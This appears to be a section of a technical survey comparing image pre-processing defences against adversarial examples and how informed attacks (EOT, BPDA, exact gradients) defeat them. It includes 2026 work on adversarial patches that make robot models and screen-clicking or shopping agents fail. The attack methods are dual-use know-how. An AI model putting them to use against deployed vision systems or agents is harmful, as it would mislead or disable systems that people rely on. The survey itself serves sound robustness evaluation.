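Researchers objected early to testing random transformations only against attackers unaware of them. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that such transformations greatly weakened its strongest attack and only slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. But it pointed out that both this result and Guo and colleagues' result assumed an attacker who made no use of the defence, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle.

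The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that were claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, where the defence, by design, leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. This is a form of gradient masking, the general term for any defence that hides useful gradients without removing the network's weakness. The team defeated six of the seven completely, including the input transformations of Guo and colleagues, and one partially.

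They first reproduced the earlier result on an Inception v3 network, where the strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60% at a dissimilarity of 0.01. They then gave the attacker knowledge of the transformation, using EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both techniques against total variation minimisation and quilting. For each of 1,000 images, the attacker had to make the network output a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any wrong label. At the same dissimilarity, the attack succeeded every time, and accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0%.

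The smallest dissimilarity that Guo and colleagues considered was 0.01, a sixth of the 0.06 in their main comparison. On an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, it corresponds to a typical change of 0.005, or slightly more than one grey level. (The text of the 2018 paper gives this change as 0.05, but its results table has 0.005.) At that size, the transformations preserved accuracy only when the attacker did not know about them.

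Athalye and colleagues seem to have used an ordinary Inception v3 instead of a network trained on transformed images, so their test wasn't an exact repeat of the one after retraining. Retraining probably wouldn't have stopped the attack, since fine-tuning made the informed attacks on BaRT more successful.

In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues note, after corresponding with Guo and colleagues, that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the system does it. The most obvious thing to keep secret is the database of a million patches, which could be chosen in far more ways than a JPEG quality setting. An attacker could still collect a million other patches from ImageNet and average over several such substitute databases. It is an open question whether the resulting perturbation would still fool the classifier when the defense uses the real database.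 An evaluator could test this by giving the attacker everything except the patches.

### Combining weak defences

In the gray-box test, Guo and colleagues got their best result against DeepFool by combining three transformations. Athalye and colleagues attacked each transformation separately and cited earlier evidence that combinations add little protection.

That evidence comes from He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. One defence they tested was feature squeezing, here a detector that compares predictions for the original image, a version with reduced bit depth and a median-filtered version.

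Their attack on bit-depth reduction didn't need a stand-in gradient. They ran Carlini and Wagner's method, checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled the network, and repeated the process from several random starting points. They kept the successful image with the smallest perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, this fooled the 3-bit system on every image they tried. The perturbation had an average L2 length of 0.945, compared with 0.214 without rounding. These lengths correspond to typical changes of about four grey levels with rounding and one without. Rounding therefore gave some protection by forcing the attacker to change the image more than four times as much, but He and colleagues describe even the larger change as imperceptible.

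Fooling the full detector on CIFAR-10 took a perturbation of only 0.601, compared with 0.945 for 3-bit rounding alone. An image that gets past the full detector should also fool the 3-bit version, so 0.945 was more than an attacker needed. The first attack on rounding was probably inefficient. On MNIST, the combination helped slightly, raising the average perturbation length from 3.86 for 1-bit images to 4.76.

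He and colleagues also combined three independently designed detectors. The perturbation an attack needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three. They suggest that combining detectors adds so little because an image that fools one often fools the others.

### How much the randomness contributed

Gao and colleagues repeated published attacks on five random defences, but ran them without EOT. The attacker still passed the image through the defence at every step, but used one random draw instead of an average over several. This attacker therefore still knows the defence, unlike the gray-box attacker, who leaves it out of the attack.

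The original attack on the defence of Guo and colleagues (presumably random cropping) always succeeded, using 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradient computations. With one draw per step and a much smaller step size, the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time using only 1,000 gradient computations. Across all five defences, attacks without EOT succeeded 96.1% to 100% of the time.

This is probably because each small step follows a slightly different gradient, and over hundreds of steps the differences cancel even without EOT. EOT became useful only when the defence was much more random. Against noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps and ten draws per step, compared with 34.8% with 1,000 steps and one draw per step.

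Evaluators should try an ordinary attack with small steps first, because if it breaks the defence, they don't need expectation over transformation (EOT).

### SHIELD with its secrets removed one at a time

SHIELD is a JPEG defence whose inventors reported that it stopped up to 98% of gray-box attacks. Cornelius and colleagues, including several of SHIELD's inventors, later tested it in stages, giving the attacker more information each time.

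The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and PGD with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 16 grey levels. The attacker aimed for the label to which the attacked network gave the lowest probability. Attackers who knew the transformation used Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG. Because SHIELD uses random JPEG qualities and a vote among networks, they averaged over the four qualities and over the networks' logits.

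| What the attacker has | Knows about JPEG | Accuracy | Attacker's chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 63.3% | – |
| An ordinary network of the same architecture | No | 38.1% | 0% |
| One substitute network, trained on JPEG images | Yes | 30.3% | 0% |
| Four such substitutes | Yes | 21.4% | 0% |
| One of SHIELD's four networks | Yes | 20.3% | Shown only in a graph |
| All four of SHIELD's networks | Yes | 1.7% | 64.3% |

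An attacker with full knowledge left only 17 of the 1,000 images correctly classified. Knowing about JPEG lowered accuracy by about 8 points when the attacker had one substitute network, and using four substitutes lowered it by another 9.

Keeping SHIELD's weights secret doesn't make it secure. Four substitutes, which anyone with enough computing power could train, brought its accuracy down to 21.4%, almost as low as the theft of one real network did. About two thirds of the images that SHIELD had classified correctly now got wrong labels. The last column shows zeros because these weren't the labels the attacker wanted. An attack that aimed for any wrong label would probably have done more damage. The zeros matter if the attacker needs a specific label, for example to make a face-recognition system identify them as a particular employee. Getting a banned picture past a filter usually doesn't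 require one.

Cornelius and colleagues also trained the four networks from scratch instead of adapting them all from the same original. This made their weights less similar and lowered the fully informed attacker's targeted success rate from 64.3% to 48.9%. Accuracy under that attack was 2.2%, so the change made little difference to an attacker who would accept any wrong label.

The retest also uncovered a mistake in SHIELD's original evaluation. The new paper's first author noticed that the adversarial images fooled one implementation of SHIELD but not the public one, although both used the same settings. The public code cropped each image to its centre before classification. Such cropping is normal in training but usually switched off for testing, and the original attacks hadn't accounted for it. The adversarial images fooled the public implementation too once the crop was turned off.

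Cornelius and colleagues report that the crop contributed significantly to SHIELD's published robustness. SHIELD's published accuracies therefore measure compression and cropping together, and the figures for plain JPEG may do so too. In effect, SHIELD's inventors had unknowingly run a gray-box test of cropping, which does well in such tests.

### Robots and software agents in 2026

Recent tests have moved from classifiers to systems that act on images, such as robots that follow spoken or written instructions and agents that click on a computer screen. An attack succeeds if the robot fails its task or the agent clicks in the wrong place.

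*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) attacks π0, a model that converts camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. The attack places a visible patch over about 2% of the image from a simulated robot's wrist camera. With no defence, the patch caused the robot to fail an average of 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. JPEG compression at quality 75 or higher often failed to stop the attack. At quality 50 and below, the attack's success rate fell to 0–12% on three of four groups of tasks, and to 16–21% on the fourth, which contains longer tasks.

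Tae and Lee then included JPEG compression when optimising the patch. At quality 50, the success rate rose from 2% for the unaware attack to 28.7% for the informed one, still far below the rate without compression. They therefore describe compression as a simple mitigation that doesn't make the robot fully robust.

JPEG did better here than in any of the 2018 tests, possibly because the attacker had to design one patch that works on every scene, which is harder than fitting a perturbation to each image. The patch also covers only a small part of the picture, which may have limited its effect. The informed attack may also have been weak, since Tae and Lee report only one, at one quality setting. Repeating it with more steps, several quality settings and BPDA would show whether 28.7% is close to the real limit.

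Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *ARB4WM*, a broader comparison in which they attacked four agents that learn to control simulated machines from images. They measured the share of lost performance that each defence restored, first against attackers who did not know about the defence and then against attackers who did. JPEG compression and median filtering restored the most against unaware attackers, but they also lost more of that benefit than random noise did against informed ones. Noise lost little because it had restored little, and it sometimes made performance worse. An evaluator therefore needs both scores, because a small gap between them can mean that the defence never worked.

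The defences helped most when the agent had to slide a plate, where the plate and the goal stay recognisable after compression, and least when it had to balance a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smoothing blurs the thin pole, whose exact angle the agent needs to know.

Some recent work still tests only attackers who don't know about the defence. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) made two screen-reading models click in the wrong place 75% and 73% of the time. Fixed JPEG compression or blurring reduced this to between 13% and 21%, but also lowered accuracy on clean screenshots by up to five points. Ran and Zhao label the test non-adaptive and leave informed attacks to future work, so the low figures can't show how well the defence would work against attackers who know about it.

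JPEG compression doesn't reliably weaken even attacks designed without accounting for it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a diffusion model to attack two robot models. Under very harsh compression, at quality 10, these attacks still succeeded 90% of the time on one model and 100% on the other. With reduced bit depth, they succeeded at least 98% of the time. The robots failed 23% and 14% of their tasks without any attack. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) likewise found that neither JPEG at quality 60 nor blurring stopped its patch. Large or natural-looking changes probably contain more of the coarse structure that JPEG is designed to keep.

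### Warning signs of a misleading evaluation

An informed attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of the second case, shown in the first five rows of the table below. Each should be impossible if the attack works properly. For example, an attacker with no limit on the perturbation could replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero.

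Thermometer encoding showed one of these symptoms before anyone had defeated it. When its inventors combined it with adversarial training, the model kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images from a different network, even though the second attack used less information about the model. BPDA later reduced accuracy to 30%.

The first symptom, FGSM beating I-FGSM, is a warning sign only when the attack includes the transformation. In a gray-box test, it can occur even if the test is sound.

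| Warning sign | Possible explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack is stuck | Use smaller steps, more of them, and several starting points |
| Images made on another network do more damage than the informed attack | The informed attack has a poor gradient | Try BPDA with a closer stand-in |
| An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails | The attack is faulty | Repair it before reporting any accuracy |
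| Random search finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none | The gradient is misleading | Add attacks that don't use gradients |
| Larger perturbations don't lower accuracy | The attack is stuck or the gradient is misleading | Plot accuracy against perturbation size up to complete failure |
| The attack fails on one copy of the code and works on another | The code contains an extra step, such as a crop | List every operation between the image file and the network |
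| The evaluator reports only targeted success | Many images may still get wrong labels | Report accuracy as well |
| The informed attacker prepares for only one setting | The real system may use another | Optimise for several settings together |
| One random draw decides whether an attack succeeded | The result may be luck | Classify each image many times |
| The evaluator reports each attack's average separately | A real attacker can choose the best attack for each image | Count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it |
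| The evaluator rules out a stronger attack as too slow | The defence may only delay the attacker | Run the slow attack on a small sample |

The last row also has a precedent. The inventors of a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image dismissed an attack that accounts for many of these random choices as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to carry out the attack the inventors had dismissed, and accuracy fell to 0%.

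## Choosing a stronger pre-processing step

Informed attackers defeated all five of the transformations that Guo and colleagues compared. Researchers have since redesigned JPEG for neural networks, combined dozens of random transformations, and trained other networks to redraw each image before classification. Redrawing has the best record against strong informed attacks, but the classifier still usually gets fewer than half of the attacked images right, and adversarial training does better.

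### JPEG with a table made for networks

For feature distillation, Liu and colleagues chose JPEG's quantisation steps to suit a network instead of human eyes. They measured how much the coefficient at each of the 64 frequencies varies across ordinary photographs, reasoning that a network learns most from the coefficients that vary most. They gave the 15 most variable frequencies a step of 20 and the other 49 a step of 30. Compared with standard JPEG at quality 75, these steps round the lowest frequencies more coarsely and the highest more finely.

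In a gray-box test on MobileNet, feature distillation raised average accuracy over six attacks from 3.5% to 56%. JPEG at quality 90 reached 21%, image quilting 51% and total variation minimisation 60%. Feature distillation took 0.16 seconds per image, while image quilting and total variation minimisation each took more than 30 seconds.

Liu and colleagues then attacked an Inception v3 network using BPDA, which gives the attacker a substitute for the missing derivative. They also doubled and tripled their steps.

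| Defence | Clean images | Under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68% | 34% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |
| Feature distillation, steps of 20 and 30 | 77% | 10% |
| Steps doubled | 76% | 42% |
| Steps tripled | 74% | 60% |

The paper's method keeps 60% accuracy under this attack at a setting that lowers accuracy on clean images by four points. At the setting that lowers clean accuracy by only one point, accuracy under attack is 10%. The abstract combines results from these two settings when it reports about 60% accuracy for a loss of about 1%. The four-point setting is still a much better trade-off than ordinary JPEG at quality 10.

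The 60% is probably too high, though. BPDA's simplest stand-in, the identity function, is a worse approximation the more a transformation changes the image, and tripling the quantization steps changes it a lot. *Keep It Real* shows how much the stand-in can matter. In its tests of ordinary JPEG, with perturbations of up to 8/255, an attack using the identity left a ResNet-50 with 10% accuracy, while one using a small network trained to imitate JPEG left it with 0.2% (the second attack also ran for more iterations). Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG should work on feature distillation with little change, since only the quantization step sizes differ, so it is worth running that attack before choosing this defence.

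### A barrage of random transformations

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) proposed BaRT, short for Barrage of Random Transforms, hoping that many weak defences would combine into a strong one. It has 25 transformations in ten groups, including JPEG compression, colour reduction, added noise, swirling and contrast changes. For each image, the system picks several groups, draws one transformation from each with random settings, and applies them in random order. Ten transformations can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, not counting the variation in settings.

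A network trained on transformed images had a reported ImageNet accuracy of about 65% on clean images and about 36% under an informed PGD attack. Some of the transformations have no useful derivative, so the attack used BPDA, with small networks trained to imitate the transformations.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that this attack was ineffective and had probably made BaRT look stronger than it was. They then built the best random defence they could, choosing transformations carefully and tuning their settings automatically. On the ten-class Imagenette dataset, a standard EOT attack reduced this defence's accuracy by 19%, while their own attack reduced it by 83%.

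Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a rebuilt defence instead of BaRT's original 25 transformations, so they did not measure BaRT's exact accuracy under their new attack. But they had tuned the rebuilt version to be as strong as possible, and Gao and colleagues' attack on up to six of BaRT's own transformations also succeeded nearly every time after fine-tuning. Sitawarin and colleagues did get a large improvement by combining random transformations with adversarial training, in which the network trains on images from their new attack.

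### Compression that invents detail

A learned compressor uses neural networks where JPEG uses the cosine transform. An encoder turns the image into a compact set of numbers, the software rounds them, and a decoder rebuilds the image. Engineers can train the decoder only to stay close to the original, which tends to blur fine texture. They can also train it to produce images that look like real photographs, in which case it fills in plausible detail, such as new leaf texture where compression destroyed the original.

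*Keep It Real*, by Räber, Aczel and colleagues, tests whether this realism helps against informed attackers. One of its compressors, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, which allows a comparison between two versions of the same system. The table shows accuracy for an ImageNet ResNet-50, which scores about 81% with no compression. The middle columns show accuracy under the most effective of several attacks, most of which took ten steps. The last two show accuracy under a 400-step PGD attack on 5,000 images.

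| Compression | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 4/255, 400 steps | 8/255, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 34.5% | 21.2% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

The high-realism version of CRDR beats the low-realism version in every column, and both beat JPEG under attack. Some of the gap between them exists before any attack, because low realism greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. But under the longer attack at 4/255, the high-realism version also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% compared with 17%.

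The longer attack removes much of the protection. At 4/255, accuracy with high realism fell from 36% after ten steps of PGD to 21% after 100 and 19% after 400, so reporting only the ten-step result would nearly double the accuracy that remains under the longest attack. At 8/255, accuracy was still falling slowly when the attack ended.

The remaining 19% is best read as an upper limit on true robustness, because the attacks may have been too weak. Räber and colleagues argue in their abstract that gradient masking doesn't explain the result. Raising the realism setting didn't make the loss any more jagged as the image changed, and the defence failed once the perturbation limit was large enough, as a sound test requires. But the loss was about six times as variable with either version of CRDR as with the classifier alone, and they concede in an appendix that CRDR "still exhibits some gradient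 masking", which standard PGD doesn't fully overcome. The abstract and appendix can both be right, since realism may help without adding to the masking already there. Räber and colleagues call for stronger attacks on realistic compressors.

Hyperprior, another compressor in the same study, shows how large such an error can be. An attack that used Hyperprior's own gradients left accuracy at 78.8% at 4/255, almost the same as on clean images. Random numbers worked just as well in place of those gradients, so the gradients gave the attacker no useful information. When the attacker used a trained imitation of the compressor, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

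### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a diffusion model to clean an image before classification. It first mixes the image x with random noise ε:

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

It then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. At the level normally used for CIFAR-10, a is about 0.9. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, or 41 grey levels, five times the usual attack limit of 8. Noise this large obscures the perturbation along with some image detail, and the diffusion model regenerates the missing detail.

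Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that purification moved adversarial images further from the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after. Most of that change came from the random noise. When they held the noise fixed, purification shrank a cluster of slightly different images to about a quarter of its original radius. A perturbation therefore makes less difference to the output.

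Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. They approximated the attack's gradient because computing it exactly requires differentiating through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate calculations takes too much memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists two further obstacles: the randomness, and gradients that shrink or explode over many steps.

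BPDA is little help against a diffusion purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the purifier changes even clean images substantially, so the identity is a much worse approximation of it than of JPEG or blurring. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim measured 81% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA but only 47% under an attack with better gradients.

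*ADBM* (2024) objected that Lee and Kim's gradients were still approximate and that other evaluations used too few steps or random draws. Researchers now solve the memory problem by saving only the image after each denoising step and recalculating the rest as needed. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, report that this roughly doubles the time but keeps memory use constant.

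The next table lists DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in each of these evaluations, all with a limit of 8/255. The classifiers vary, and Liu and Wei used their own version of the purifier.

| Evaluation | Attacker's gradients | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Approximate | One purification | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Better approximation | One purification | 46.8% |
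| *ADBM*, 2024 | Exact | One purification | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | Combined prediction from 50 purifications | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | Majority of 10 purifications | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | All 10 purifications | 17.2% |
| Liu and Wei, 2025 | Exact, noise known in advance | One purification | 23.7% |

After the first correction, the figures for a single purification or a combined vote are between 39% and 47%. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) used 256 images, which gives a margin of error of about six points, so these results barely differ. The two much lower figures measure different things.

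The 17.2% is for an attacker who can submit the same image ten times and needs only one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification understates this risk. A spam filter that keeps no record of earlier submissions faces this risk, but a system that takes a majority vote largely avoids it.

Liu and Wei's 23.7% is for an attacker who knows the noise before the system draws it, which is more than a white-box attacker normally knows. With unknown noise, the same purifier kept 72% under ordinary PGD and 59% with EOT. They conclude that most of the reported robustness comes from the difficulty of attacking a moving target. A defender who draws fresh noise in secret does keep some of that benefit, though better attacks keep reducing it. (Lucas and colleagues measured 67% for DiffPure with a fixed noise pattern, so their attack was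 probably weaker.)

Accuracy under attack declined similarly on ImageNet. Nie and colleagues reported 41% for a ResNet-50 and 44% for a WideResNet-50-2 at 4/255. Du and colleagues used exact gradients and measured 22% and 34% on a sample of 100 images.

Kassis and colleagues also tried an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by a measure of perceived difference instead of a maximum change per pixel. It left DiffPure with 0% accuracy on ImageNet and about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with majority voting. Such changes survive the noise DiffPure adds because they alter many neighbouring pixels together. The attack exceeds the per-pixel limit used in the other tests, so these results don't contradict the table, but a real attacker isn't bound by that limit.

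### Newer purifiers

New purifiers often report much higher accuracy than these re-evaluations, and the attack used to measure it needs checking each time. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only to guide the process. Its original evaluation reported about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the attack had no meaningful gradient. Differentiating through the guidance takes second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. With those derivatives restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 26% to 28% accuracy under majority voting, which is worse than DiffPure.

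*PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a BPDA attack in which the attacker knows the random seed. Knowing the seed makes the test harder, but the result still needs repeating with exact gradients, because in Du and colleagues' tests DiffPure kept 86% accuracy under BPDA and only 43% under exact gradients.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) pay more attention to this problem in *TARO*. Their purifier repeatedly adjusts the image by combining a heavily denoised version, which has lost more of the perturbation, with a lightly denoised one, which keeps more detail. They report better accuracy than earlier purifiers under several informed attacks, including one from *DiffBreak*. They also warn that the measured accuracy can be severely inflated if the attack doesn't differentiate through the repeated adjustments.

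The case for purification is stronger when the attacker doesn't know about it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, put purifiers in front of an AI agent that chooses products from pictures of web pages. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255 and made the change robust to ordinary web compression. A faster purifier related to DiffPure kept 85% accuracy. JPEG, bit-depth reduction and added noise kept at most 40% at settings that lowered clean accuracy no more than the purifier did. JPEG at quality 10 reached 68% but lost 7.5 points on clean pages, compared with 3 for the purifier.

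A purifier can easily damage text. Diffusion models usually work at a fixed size, and in the same study, shrinking photographs to 256 by 256 pixels lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about writing in the picture by 36 points. Processing the full-size photograph in overlapping tiles reduced the loss to 4 points, but only when the system took a vote across 20 purifications. Each purification takes 1.4 seconds, so 20 take about 28 seconds per photograph if they run one after another.

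### Changing the classifier instead

Adversarial training achieves more under the same limits. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.3% under attack at 8/255, well above any of the exact-gradient results for DiffPure. The 30 ImageNet models listed average 73% on clean images and 47% under attack at 4/255. Their clean accuracy is 8.5 points lower than that of ordinary networks with matching architectures. Adding CRDR to eleven of the best ImageNet models made every one less accurate, with and without an attack. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, gives a proof of robustness instead of a test result. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71% accuracy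 on ImageNet against any perturbation with an L2 length of up to 0.5. On a 224-by-224 image, that length corresponds to a typical change of a third of a grey level, whereas a limit of 4/255 allows a length of 6.1. Kassis and colleagues point out that the proof also takes thousands of classifications per image.

A defender who can replace the classifier should therefore start with adversarial training. One who has to keep an existing classifier can choose between realistic compression and diffusion purification. The two give similar accuracy under strong attacks, but compression is much faster. CRDR processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while a purifier that Lee and Kim proposed takes more than an hour. Feature distillation needs less computation than either, but its good result comes from a test against a weaker attack.

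The table lists the drawbacks of each option and the hardest tests for it. The figures are for ImageNet unless marked otherwise. They come from different classifiers and attacks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Option | Clean accuracy lost | Extra computation | Hardest test | Accuracy in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 4 points | Very little | Informed, BPDA | 0% |
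| Feature distillation, tripled steps | 4 points | About 0.05 seconds per image | Informed, BPDA | 60% |
| BaRT | About 11 points | Several transformations per image, plus retraining | Informed, improved attack on a rebuilt version (Imagenette) | Reduced by 83% |
| CRDR, high realism | 19 points | Three times the classifier's own running time | Informed, 400 steps, 4/255 | 19% |
| DiffPure | 9 to 13 points | Many denoising steps per image | Informed, exact gradients, 4/255 | 22% to 34% |
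| DiffPure with majority vote | Varies with the classifier | The same steps for every vote | Informed, low-frequency changes | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.5 points on average | None at test time, but costly training | Informed, AutoAttack, 4/255 | 47% on average |
| Randomised smoothing | More as the noise increases | Thousands of classifications per image | Proof covering every attacker, L2 length up to 0.5 | 71% |
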